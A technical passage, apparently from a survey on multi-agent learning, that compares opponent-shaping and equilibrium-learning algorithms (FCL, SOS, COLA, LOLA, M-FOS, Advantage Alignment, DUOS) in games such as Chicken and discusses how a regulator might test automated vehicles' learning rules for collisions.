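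Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL), by Jacq and colleagues, tries to reach the same bargain in symmetric games and make deviation unprofitable. Each copy estimates three quantities for the other player: its payoff from cooperating, $V^c$, its best payoff from deviating while others cooperate, $V^d$, and the most it can get while others punish it, $V^r$. The number of punishment rounds is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil,$$

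where the brackets mean rounding up. In the severe version of Chicken, these values are 0 for cooperating, 1 for deviating and −1 under punishment, so one round is enough. Jacq and colleagues found that adding an extra round made FCL more robust in practice.

Over 20 runs of repeated games, including a mild version of Chicken, neither of two standard selfish learners ever scored more against FCL than another FCL agent did. This supports the claim that FCL is a learning equilibrium, although the tests covered only two of the many possible deviations.

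The proof assumes that copies share their exploration times, so that neither mistakes the other's exploration for a deviation. In the experiments, the copies did this by using a common random seed. DiGiovanni and Zell warn that two copies aiming for different cooperative outcomes could each conclude that the other is defecting, and punish each other forever.

This could happen in Chicken, where several plans are equally good for the pair. Suppose each copy follows a plan in which it goes first. Both drive straight and collide, and each concludes that the other has deviated. The punishment is also to drive straight, so they collide again, and each collision gives both a new reason to punish. A formula that prescribes one round of punishment can therefore cause endless crashes. Shared estimates and a common rule for breaking ties would prevent this, but an approver has to check that copies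 with different owners will have them.

*Kant-Q* (2026) names FCL as the earlier method closest to it in goal, but instead looks for an equilibrium that gives all agents in a symmetric game equal rewards. The paper also explains why an older algorithm, Friend-Q, fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent assumes that the other will help it by cooperating while it defects, so both defect. In Chicken, the same assumption would send both drivers straight ahead.

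### What no algorithm can guarantee

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled learning cannot satisfy some demands for convergence. In uncoupled learning, a player's updates can depend on everyone's strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) explains that no smooth uncoupled rule reliably converges in certain families of games, even though each game has a single Nash equilibrium.

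The proof uses a three-player game with a randomised equilibrium, in which each player's equilibrium strategy depends on payoffs that the player cannot see. The player's learning rule must therefore leave its strategy unchanged at the equilibrium whatever those payoffs are. This means that the update cannot react to small changes in the player's own strategy, so its derivative with respect to that strategy is zero. As a result, the eigenvalues of the system's matrix of derivatives, which determine whether the system returns to equilibrium, add up to zero. The stability that the theorem demands would require them all to have negative real parts, which is impossible with a sum of zero.

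*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) narrows this result. It points out that agents with additional internal variables can learn the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample without seeing others' payoffs. An approver therefore shouldn't reject a convergence claim just because the algorithm is uncoupled.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows that a randomised equilibrium is unstable under the learning dynamics it studies if another outcome would be better for every player. This result uses a weaker notion of stability, which does not require learners to return to the equilibrium. In Chicken, both drivers would prefer that both yield, so the randomised equilibrium is unstable and its low crash rate is a poor prediction of how uncoupled learners will behave.

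Computing an equilibrium in advance avoids the impossibility theorem, but can be impractical. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that going directly to a fixed equilibrium works in every game. But a single step of this method is as hard as finding the equilibrium, which no algorithm can do efficiently in general unless two classes of computational problems, P and PPAD, are the same. This isn't a problem in Chicken, which has only four outcomes, but it makes AWESOME's guarantee less useful in large games.

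The Impossible Market, a game with no Nash equilibrium, comes from Letcher's 2020 proof that reasonable gradient methods cannot converge in every game. Levi and colleagues found that naive learners and exact LOLA agents cycle endlessly in this game, and their rewards periodically fall, typically below −1. A method that samples possible opponent responses did converge, to the outcome where both players use their Stackelberg strategies.

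Loftin and Oliehoek's result is the most relevant to meetings between different learners. They show that no algorithm can do as well as the best fixed action against every adaptive partner, even if the partner would eventually settle down whenever the agent committed to one action. The partner can keep increasing how long the agent must stick to an action before benefiting. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the unavoidable shortfall is about 0.06 in their three-action game and approaches 0.5 in very large games.

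This problem arises even with simple learners. Fictitious play responds to the frequencies of all its opponent's past actions, so no fixed memory limit applies to it. If a driver has yielded to a fictitious-play learner 10,000 times and now wants to teach it to yield, the driver would have to go straight and collide with it 102 times before it changed its behaviour. After 100,000 rounds of yielding, it would take 1,011 collisions. CMLeS and Manipulator do not guarantee a near-best response against fictitious play, because it lies outside their target class.

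*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that limiting an opponent's memory is not enough in games whose situation changes from round to round, because learning can be infeasible there even against opponents with no memory of past play. The paper also requires that the opponent's way of responding stay the same over time, a condition that another learner would normally violate.

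### Short encounters and private payoffs

Many of the guarantees apply only after an initial learning period. The criteria that DiGiovanni and Zell describe permit a period whose length depends on the required accuracy, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs. Severe games therefore take longer to learn. Payoffs span 101 points in the severe version of Chicken, compared with 4 in Baby Chicken. Under a standard statistical bound, the severe version requires about 640 times as many rounds to estimate an average payoff to within the same number of points.

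DiGiovanni and Zell also note that even when convergence takes only polynomial time, copies may incur significant losses before they coordinate. AWESOME and CMLeS have no bound under which their average regret relative to the equilibrium goes to zero. Early losses matter for two cars on a narrow street, which may have only seconds to work out who goes first and may never meet again.

*A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2013) describes an approach that can work with much less data. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible models of the other driver, updates it with each observation, and maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. This works well if a few characteristics explain a driver's behaviour in many situations, which Hoang and Low argue is true of human drivers. But the result is optimal only relative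 to the initial beliefs, so the agent can still do badly against an opponent that the designer never considered.

Private payoffs are another obstacle. AWESOME and Manipulator need to know the payoffs in advance, and UCRG and FCL observe the other player's rewards during play. Competing delivery firms are unlikely to reveal how much they value a minute's delay. DiGiovanni and Zell point out that an agent that doesn't know the other's payoffs cannot calculate an efficient outcome at the start and may not know which actions would punish a deviation. The S-Algorithm avoids this problem but gives up the guarantees against other opponents. A related algorithm, M-Qubed, seems to balance both goals in experiments, but this has not been proved.

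### Limiting where learning can go

An approver may not need the agents to converge at all. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, propose proving that learning never leaves a set of acceptable strategies. If $x$ stands for all the agents' strategies, $F(x)$ for the direction in which they learn and $\gamma$ for the step size, a set $S$ is a trapping region if

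$$x+\gamma F(x)\in \operatorname{int}S\quad\text{for every }x\in S,$$

where $\operatorname{int}S$ is the set without its boundary. Every step from inside the region therefore ends inside it. For sufficiently small steps, it is enough to check the boundary, because learning would have to cross it to escape.

Czechowski and Oliehoek apply this to four traffic-light controllers that learn how to divide green time. They look for a region in which every direction always gets enough green time, whether or not the controllers settle on a fixed plan. When the learning rules are known and sufficiently smooth, a computer can check the region's boundary rigorously. Otherwise, it can test sample points, but this may miss places where the controllers can leave the region. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could use the method to approve the algorithms of automated road users before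 release.

The slopes for Chicken in the previous section show what such a check can reveal. Take two naive learners, one of which yields more than 99 percent of the time and the other less. With small steps, the cautious driver becomes more cautious and the bold one bolder, so they stay in this region, and the probability of a collision never exceeds 1 percent in any round. Now take two exact LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 0.01, both of which yield less than half the time. Their slopes push both towards driving straight, so they cannot leave that region either, and they end up colliding in every round. (Strictly, these regions touch the limits of 0 and 1 on probabilities, so the definition needs a small adjustment.)

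The check requires knowing the learning rules of all the agents in the encounter, so it suits copies and other approved products, but not attackers or unknown makes. For the delivery vans, an approver could require a trapping region with an acceptable crash rate when copies meet, and a fallback that limits the probability of a crash when a van meets anyone else. Targeted optimality is useful to the owner, but the approver should accept it only within those limits, since it can reward an agent for driving straight at a cautious opponent.

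The table compares the six algorithms. "No" means that the works discussed here provide no such guarantee.

| Property | AWESOME | CMLeS | Manipulator | S-Algorithm | UCRG | FCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to equilibrium in self-play | One-round game | One-round game | Payoff near that of an undominated equilibrium | No | Average payoff of a repeated-game equilibrium | Repeated game, if symmetric |
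| Near-best response to a target class | Stationary opponents | Bounded memory | Bounded memory | No | No | No |
| Maximin floor against any opponent | No | Yes | Yes | No | A goal, if told that the opponent is not a copy | No |
| Pareto efficiency in self-play | No | No | Yes | In most repeated games | In the long run | In symmetric games |
| Regret bound against the egalitarian bargain | No | No | No | No | Order $(\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | No |
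| Learning equilibrium | No | No | No | No | No | In symmetric games |
| Information about others' payoffs | In advance | In advance | In advance | None | Observed during play | Observed during play |
| What copies need | The same equilibrium | A signal to identify each other | Random exploration at first | High initial aspirations | Knowledge that they face a copy | Shared exploration times |

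## Changing the algorithm so that copies do not collide

Two shaping agents collide in Chicken because each drives straight and waits for the other to learn to yield. Shaping also has benefits, such as cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so most developers would rather fix it than remove it. They can weaken the shaping where it does harm, make the agents' forecasts consistent with each other, give the agents a different objective, or train them against copies.

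### Weakening the shaping near equilibrium

Letcher and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) as a compromise between LOLA and LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's next step without trying to steer it. Let $g$ be the LookAhead step of both agents taken together, and $h$ the shaping term that LOLA would add to it. SOS moves the agents by

$$g+\omega h,\qquad 0\le\omega\le 1,$$

and recomputes the weight $\omega$ at every step. It takes the smaller of two values.

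The first value depends on direction. If $h$ points broadly the same way as $g$, it is 1. If the two conflict, it is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{a\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{|g\cdot h|}\right\},$$

where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This means that shaping can cancel at most a fraction $a$ of LookAhead's progress. The second value depends on how close the agents are to a resting point of naive learning. Once the naive gradients are small, it equals their squared length, so the shaping fades out as the agents approach such a point.

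For example, suppose that in the Tandem game the riders' total force is 1.2, slightly above the naive resting value of 1, and the look-ahead rate is 0.1. LookAhead gives each rider a slope of −0.32, so the riders ease off. LOLA adds a shaping term of +0.48, which makes the net slope +0.16, so its riders push harder. With $a=0.5$, SOS reduces the weight on shaping to a third, so the net slope is −0.16 and the riders ease off. In 300 runs with this setting, SOS riders reached the naive resting point and had an average loss of 0. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS agents learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents did.

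Letcher and colleagues also prove that, with small enough steps, SOS agents that start near a stable resting point converge to it. These agents almost never settle at a strict saddle, a resting point that learners leave in at least one direction. The randomised equilibrium of Chicken is a strict saddle, so SOS agents taking small steps should end up with one driver yielding and the other going straight. The theorem gives no threshold for the step size, and it covers only starting points close to the resting point.

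With larger steps, the safeguards can fail completely in Chicken. If two copies drive straight in every round and the look-ahead rate is 0.1, the slope formula for shaping agents given earlier has a naive part of +99, an anticipation part of −990 and a shaping part of −1,010. The first two parts sum to −891, so LookAhead already favours driving straight. Shaping has the same sign, so the first test allows it in full. The second test does too, because the naive gradient is far from zero. SOS therefore takes exactly the same step as straight-line LOLA. The first test fails because it uses LookAhead as the standard of good behaviour, and LookAhead is itself arrogant in Chicken at this rate.

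### Making the forecasts consistent

Willi and colleagues took a different approach with Consistent LOLA (COLA). A LOLA agent wrongly treats its copy as a naive learner. In higher-order LOLA, the agent instead assumes that its copy uses LOLA, or that the copy assumes the agent uses LOLA, and so on, but the steps may not converge as the order increases. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1 and a total force of 1, the naive step is 0, the LOLA step is 4, and the next two orders give steps of 12 and 28.

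COLA avoids the sequence by looking for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly. If $f^1$ and $f^2$ are the two agents' steps, $L^1$ and $L^2$ their losses, and $\eta$ the look-ahead rate, the rules must satisfy

$$f^1=-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f^2),\qquad f^2=-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1+f^1,\theta^2)$$

for every pair of strategies. Willi and colleagues represent each rule by a small neural network. They train the networks on random pairs of strategies to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of these equations, and only then let the agents play.

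As noted earlier, COLA riders still push too hard in the Tandem game. The proof that no consistent linear rule can avoid this is short. Suppose that both riders stop whenever $x+y=1$, so that their rules have the form $f^1=a(x+y-1)$ and $f^2=b(x+y-1)$. Putting these into the first equation and comparing coefficients gives

$$a=-2\eta(1+b)^2\quad\text{and}\quad a=-2\eta(1+b+b^2).$$

Both equations can hold only if $b=0$, meaning that rider 2 never moves. But the second equation has no solution with $b=0$, so no such pair of rules exists.

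Consistency has other benefits. In the Tandem game, COLA converged at high look-ahead rates at which LOLA and SOS diverged. In a version of the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide ten dollars and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that reliably found the even split.

A drawback of COLA is that several pairs of rules can be consistent. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, one pair rests at a total force of −1 and another at 2. Two developers could therefore implement COLA correctly and still sell agents that mispredict each other. However, Willi and colleagues found nearly the same rules each time they repeated the training. COLA also requires the opponent's payoffs and current strategy, which a rival company is unlikely to share.

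### COLA's Chicken experiment

Willi and colleagues tested these methods on the severe version of Chicken, with look-ahead rates of 0.04 and 0.5. At the higher rate, straight-line LOLA and SOS crashed. COLA, higher-order LOLA, exact LOLA and competitive gradient descent swerved. (Competitive gradient descent, by Schäfer and Anandkumar, has each agent play its part of a Nash equilibrium of a simplified local game.)

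The mismatch scores suggest that COLA's success here is not evidence that consistent forecasts prevent collisions. At the rate of 0.5, COLA's score was 0.03, which is nearly perfect. But competitive gradient descent and fourth-order LOLA also swerved, with scores of 2,330 and 4,320, so something other than consistency kept them from crashing. SOS crashed with a score of only 475.

Willi and colleagues prove that competitive gradient descent amounts to higher-order LookAhead and does not shape the other agent's learning. Agents trained with it defected in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even at a high look-ahead rate, so a developer who chose it for its behaviour in Chicken would lose the cooperation that made shaping attractive.

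### Conflicting results for exact LOLA

Exact LOLA agents swerved in the COLA experiment but collided in the experiment by Levi and colleagues. Levi and colleagues cite the COLA experiment as support for their theory, but do not mention the swerving. Lu and colleagues also ran LOLA, as a baseline for M-FOS, and the formula they give is the exact version. In self-play, their LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which corresponds to a collision in about 86 percent of encounters.

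| Experiment | Assumed step | Own step | What the agents adjust | Result for exact LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willi and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | Log-odds of yielding | Swerves |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Log-odds of yielding | Collides |
| Levi and colleagues | 25 | 0.1 | Not stated | Collides |

The payoffs can't explain the difference, because all three experiments used the same ones. The gap between the assumed step and the real one can't explain it either, because Lu and colleagues' agents collided even though the two steps were equal, as they were in Willi and colleagues' experiment. Both groups also started from random strategies with the same spread.

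That leaves the doubling of the look-ahead rate from 0.5 to 1, but this doesn't seem to be enough either. Suppose two exact LOLA agents start by yielding half the time and adjust their log-odds at a rate of 0.5. Each forecasts that the other will yield 99.8 percent of the time after its next step. Driving straight is better when the other yields more than 99 percent of the time, so each lowers its own probability of yielding to 43 percent. After eight steps, that probability is about 6 percent. By this calculation, Willi and colleagues' agents should also have collided from an even start.

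If one driver starts out much more cautious than the other, it may become the one that yields, so uneven starts could explain the disagreement. A detail of one of the programs could also be responsible. Willi and colleagues report the swerving in their text, but the caption of their Chicken plot lists only the straight-line version of LOLA. Because the disagreement remains unexplained, an approver shouldn't accept "we use the exact version" as a fix.

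### Changing the objective

Levi and colleagues keep the shaping but change the agent's objective. Approximating the Stackelberg strategy more closely would not stop copies from colliding. Their sampling method, SaSa, approximates it more closely and consistently found the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, where naive learners and exact LOLA often missed it. But in Chicken, the Stackelberg strategy is to drive straight, so a closer approximation would make copies collide more reliably.

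They therefore replace the agent's own payoff with a welfare function $w$ of both players' payoffs. The agent still assumes that the opponent will respond selfishly:

$$x_{\text{WE}}=\arg\max_x\ w\bigl(x,\,y^*(x)\bigr),$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the opponent's best response to $x$. When both players choose in this way, Levi and colleagues call the result a welfare equilibrium. With $R^x$ and $R^y$ for the two payoffs, their two main alternatives to the agent's own payoff are

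$$w_{\text{lowest}}=\min(R^x,R^y),\qquad w_{\text{equal}}=-\,|R^x-R^y|.$$

Suppose a driver in Chicken yields with probability $p$ and wants to raise the lower of the two payoffs. If $p$ is below 0.99, a selfish opponent yields, and the payoffs are $1-p$ for the driver and $-(1-p)$ for the opponent. The lower payoff therefore rises with $p$, reaching −0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If $p$ is above 0.99, the opponent goes straight, and the driver gets −1 at best. The driver therefore does best by yielding 99 percent of the time. If a copy reasons the same way, the two play the randomised equilibrium and collide on average once in 10,000 encounters.

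That rate holds only between copies. If a driver always goes straight against an agent that keeps swerving 99 percent of the time, they collide in one encounter out of a hundred. To be safe with drivers that aren't its copies, the agent has to keep adapting or have a separate fallback.

The lowest-payoff rule fails in Bach or Stravinsky. In this game, a couple get 2 and 1 if both go to hear Bach, 1 and 2 if both go to hear Stravinsky, and nothing if they go separately. The lower payoff is 1 at either concert, so the rule doesn't favour either one, and two copies could end up at different concerts. The equality rule breaks the tie by having each go to their own favourite two thirds of the time. They then meet only four times in nine on average and get an average of 0.67 each, less than either would get if they always went together to the concert they like less.

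In the Eagle Game, which Levi and colleagues invented for the purpose, it is the equality rule that fails badly:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 1 | −4, −1 |
| Defect | −2, −3 | 2, 3 |

If each player pursues its own payoff as a leader, the row player cooperates, hoping to get 4, and the column player defects, hoping for 3. They get −4 and −1. With the lowest-payoff rule, both prefer mutual defection, which gives them 2 and 3. With the equality rule, the column player chooses at random and the row player defects, so both average 0. Their payoffs are equal, but both would do better with mutual defection.

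| Game | Own payoff | Lowest payoff | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −100, −100 | −0.01, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | Tie between two concerts | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Eagle Game | −4, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Levi and colleagues know of no welfare function that works in every game.

Both rules also depend on how the owners measure their payoffs. Suppose driver 1's owner adds five points to each of driver 1's payoffs in Chicken. Driver 1's preferences stay the same, but driver 2's payoff is now the lower one in every outcome. Under the lowest-payoff rule, driver 1 would therefore always give way and driver 2 would always go straight. An owner that can report its own payoffs could exploit this by reporting low ones.

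Levi and colleagues propose to correct for the scale by measuring each payoff relative to what the player expects as leader, and dividing by the size of its arrogance penalty:

$$\bar R^x=\frac{R^x-R^x_{\text{lead}}}{\left|R^x_{\text{lead}}-R^x_{\text{both lead}}\right|}.$$

With the correction, adding a constant to a player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number makes no difference. But the agent has to work out both players' Stackelberg strategies and best responses before it can start, so Levi and colleagues consider the correction better suited to preparation in advance than to learning during play. The correction also doesn't stop an owner from misreporting its payoffs in other ways.

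### Choosing a welfare function by trial

Since no welfare function works everywhere, Levi and colleagues let the agent find a suitable one. Their algorithm, Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe), treats each function on a fixed menu as an option to try, like one of several slot machines with unknown payouts. It works as follows:

1. The agent begins many parallel runs and picks a welfare function at random for each.
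2. In each run, a shaping algorithm pursues the chosen function for a fixed number of steps. The agent then records its own final payoff.
3. All agents, including the opponents, reset their strategies.
4. For each new run, the agent draws one recorded result at random for each function, and adopts the function whose result was highest.

In the Chicken experiment, the menu contained the agent's own payoff, the lowest payoff and equality. The agents used exact LOLA for shaping, with the same settings that had led to the collision. Each of the three episodes had 100 parallel runs of 1,000 steps, and Levi and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds.

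Against naive learners, WelFuSe soon chose its own payoff every time and earned +1, as much as plain LOLA. In self-play, both copies switched from their own payoff to a mixture of the other two functions and avoided the crash, even though each still wrongly assumed that the other was a naive learner.

Levi and colleagues conclude that WelFuSe has "solved the chicken catastrophe". This is true of the simulation, but the method depends on several conditions that may not hold on real roads.

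The agent has to know the other agent's payoffs, both to forecast how that agent will learn and to compute the welfare function. It also has to see that agent's current strategy. Rival delivery firms would have to exchange this information, and each could gain by misreporting it.

The resets are harder to arrange. Levi and colleagues expect developers to run the search in simulation before deploying the result against an opponent that is just starting to learn. A van's actual opponents will have been learning for months, and the owner can't make them forget a bad first encounter. If the search continues on the road, the early collisions between copies described above will be real.

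Step 4 also handles rare disasters badly. Suppose that pursuing its own payoff earns the agent +1 in nine runs out of ten and −100 in the tenth, while the lowest-payoff rule always earns 0. Pursuing its own payoff averages −9.1, but looks better in nine out of ten comparisons of single results. Comparing averages would avoid this, and an approver could reasonably insist on it. An average over a few hundred runs would still miss a collision that happens once in a million encounters.

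The experiment also tests the agent against naive learners and copies separately. In a real market, a van might first meet a hundred naive learners and correctly conclude that it should pursue its own payoff. If it then meets a copy with the same history, both drive straight. To avoid this, the agent has to recognise what kind of learner it is facing before the first dangerous encounter, and WelFuSe has no way to do this. Testing the agent against a mix of both opponents would reveal the problem that separate tests miss.

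Finally, the menu may not contain a suitable function. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids a menu by giving each agent an adjustable concern for the other. Agent 1 minimises $L^1+c_1L^2$ instead of its own loss $L^1$, agent 2 minimises $L^2+c_2L^1$ instead of $L^2$, and both use SOS to learn their strategies. A positive weight means goodwill and a negative one means hostility. Each agent also adjusts its weight as it learns, taking into account how much the other's weight has tended to change in response to its own.

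In the Tandem game, two riders with weights of 1 settle at a total force of 0.5 and can each have a loss of −0.25, better than the 0 they can each have at the Nash equilibrium. If the weights settle where $c_1c_2=1$, the two objectives are the same apart from a constant factor, so they no longer conflict. In Chicken, two drivers with weights of 1 would both want to avoid collisions and would not care who yielded. But Chicken was not among the six games that Qiao and colleagues tested. Their convergence proof requires very small learning steps, and their method, like SOS, needs access to the opponent's payoffs and learning process.

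### Training against copies

The methods described so far build assumptions about the opponent into the update rule. M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues, learns from experience instead, so its behaviour towards copies depends largely on the partners it trained with.

The partners are naive learners at first and other M-FOS agents by the end. Lu and colleagues change the mixture slowly enough that the agents always play nearly as well as possible against it. They call training between M-FOS agents "meta-self-play", because the agents compete at choosing strategies and not just moves. The schedule draws on Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, which selects one equilibrium among several. Players start from a shared guess about how a rational opponent behaves, then repeatedly adjust to each other until they settle on an equilibrium.

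The schedule worked well in the severe version of Chicken. The first two columns of numbers below are the average payoffs that Lu and colleagues report. The last column follows from the combined payoff, which each collision lowers by 200 points.

| First agent and opponent | First agent | Opponent | Collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 | About 1 |
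| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 | About 3 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 | About 4 |
| M-FOS with a learned first strategy and LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 | About 50 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 | About 8,600 |

M-FOS loses to LOLA at first because it has to start with a random strategy. LOLA usually goes straight after a single update, and M-FOS learns to give way. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first strategy as well, it beat LOLA. Its owner's payoff rose from −0.94 to 0.5, but the collision rate rose more than tenfold, so an approver who looked only at the owner's payoff would approve the more dangerous version.

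The algorithms in each of the table's pairings trained against each other, so the M-FOS agent that exploits naive learners may not be the one that does well with its copies. By the end of the schedule, the agent trains only with copies and may have lost some of its skill against naive learners. Lu and colleagues also do not report how M-FOS agents from separate training runs behave when they meet. An approver should therefore ask for the results of one frozen M-FOS network against all the opponents it is likely to meet.

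Meta-self-play also works beyond small payoff tables. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses two points. Two M-FOS agents averaged 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two agents using a standard learning method. The M-FOS agents used only a record of recent play and did not read each other's strategies.

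### Advantage Alignment

More recently, researchers have tried to make shaping simple enough for large neural networks. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) use neither LOLA's imagined opponent step nor the larger game of M-FOS. They assume that the opponent tries to maximise its own return and chooses actions more often the more it expects to gain from them.

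Their method uses advantages. The advantage $A_t$ of the move in round $t$ is how much better it turned out than the player's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well the encounter has gone for agent 1 so far. If it has gone well, the agent learns to favour actions that help the opponent, and if it has gone badly, actions that hurt it.

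Duque and colleagues found over ten random seeds that this produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, their agents cooperated with copies and weren't exploited by an opponent that always defects. They also prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so agents that have reached one don't push each other away from it, as LOLA agents do in the Tandem game. They show that the LOLA update can be written in a similar form, so the new method might share some of LOLA's problems.

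Chicken is not among the games in their main experiments, and a small calculation gives reason for concern. Suppose that two copies yield half the time, so that each averages −25 per round, and have just collided. The advantage of that collision was −75 for each. If they collide again in the next round, with $\gamma=0.9$, the modified advantage of driving straight is

$$-75+\beta\cdot 0.9\cdot(0.9\cdot(-75))\cdot(-75)\approx-75+4{,}556\,\beta.$$

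This is positive if $\beta$ exceeds about 0.016. (Programs often rescale advantages to a standard spread, which makes the threshold about 0.7.) Above the threshold, each copy learns from a second collision to drive straight after a first one, because doing so hurts an opponent that has just hurt it. Retaliation loses a point or two in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it supports cooperation, but in Chicken it loses 100 points each time. This result comes from calculating a single update, not from a simulation, so it doesn't prove that the copies would keep crashing, but it gives an approver a specific case to test.

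The method is much easier to scale than its predecessors because it only modifies a quantity that standard learning programs already compute. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, citing its performance in complex settings and its low compute requirements as reasons for the choice. The method still needs an estimate of the opponent's advantage, and hence information about the opponent's rewards. Lee and colleagues point out that it needs information about the opponent at every policy update, so an agent that keeps learning after release would need that information too.

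In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used Advantage Alignment in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk over a century. With the original settings, selfish learning did about as well as cooperation, so they made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and common interests. In this modified version, the Advantage Alignment agents ended with the highest total wealth of the methods compared, and spent less on reducing climate risk than agents with strong environmental incentives.

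This second success is not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors.

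## Testing against copies, other learners and trained exploiters

Most of the repairs in the previous section worked in experiments their designers chose, but an approver also needs to know how the finished algorithm behaves with partners the designer didn't choose. A sensible test plan starts with exact copies, then uses copies from other training runs, different learning algorithms, and finally opponents trained to exploit the algorithm. The early tests take few resources, and an algorithm that fails them needs no further testing. The later tests take more but catch failures the early ones miss.

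Lee and colleagues ran all four kinds of test on their own algorithm, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). In Chicken, DUOS does very well with copies of itself but crashes almost constantly with some other learners.

### How DUOS learns

Matches in DUOS, the system whose frozen update rule appeared in the first section, last 20 rounds. A strategy distinguishes five situations. After each match, the rule takes in how often each situation arose, what the opponent did in it, what the agent earned in it, and how likely the agent currently is to take each action. For each situation, it then shifts the log-odds of the milder action by at most 1. An agent that yields half the time can therefore yield at most 73 percent of the time after one match.

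Lee and colleagues trained the rule on "lifetimes" of 100 matches, each starting from random strategies. At first, 40 percent of the training weight went to copies, 40 percent to naive learners, and 10 percent each to opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. The rule's score for a lifetime is a weighted sum of its payoffs,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{100} w_k V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the agent's expected payoff after $k$ updates. The weights $w_k$ are about 16 times as large in the first ten matches as in the last fifty, so a rule that learns slowly scores badly.

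When two copies meet in training, $V_k$ is the mean of their two payoffs, so a rule gains nothing by exploiting its own copy, because the copy's loss also counts against it. Against any other opponent, only its own payoff counts. Training therefore pushes DUOS towards outcomes that are good for both sides when it meets a copy, but gives it no such incentive to avoid harming other opponents.

Testers have to let the agent keep learning during the test, because testing only its final strategy can miss how it affects other learners. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS got naive learners to cooperate in 93 percent of rounds by the last match, while it mostly defected. Lee and colleagues then reran the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start. The naive learners ended up cooperating in only 14 percent of rounds, and DUOS's payoff in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37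 per round.

### Exact copies

In the mild version of Chicken that Lee and colleagues use, drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A driver who always swerves is therefore guaranteed at least 1. DUOS averaged 2.92 per round against itself, close to the 3 each driver gets when both always swerve.

The approver cares about crashes, and an average payoff only limits how many there can have been. Let $k$ be the fraction of rounds that end in a crash and $T$ the two drivers' combined payoff per round. A round without a crash pays the pair 5 or 6 points, so

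$$5(1-k)\le T\le 6(1-k),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad 1-\frac{T}{5}\le k\le 1-\frac{T}{6}.$$

For two copies of DUOS, $T$ is 5.84, so the crash rate could be as low as zero or as high as 2.7 percent, or 27 crashes in a lifetime of 1,000 rounds. Testers should therefore count the crashes directly.

Some crashes must have occurred, because each lifetime starts from random strategies. Two drivers using random strategies should crash in about a quarter of the rounds in their first match, or about five times in 20 rounds. The specification for delivery vans counts every crash from the first meeting after release, so DUOS would fail it almost at once. A developer could start each agent from a cautious strategy instead, but that would be a different product and need its own test.

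A good self-play score is also weak evidence if the developer trained for it. DUOS met copies in 40 percent of its early training, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked. A bad score is more informative. M-FOS and SHAPER, both trained only against naive learners, had the two lowest self-play scores in Chicken among the tournament's entrants. An approver could have rejected both after this first test. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHAPER, which replaces the two networks of M-FOS with one that keeps its memory from one match to the next.

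### Copies from other training runs

Two companies might build agents from the same published method, or one company might retrain its product while older versions are still in use. The agents then share a design but start training from different random numbers and may learn to behave differently.

DUOS passes this test. Lee and colleagues trained five rules that differed only in random seed and paired them with one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation developed in much the same way whether or not the two rules came from the same run. The score of 2.92 in Chicken also includes pairs from different runs.

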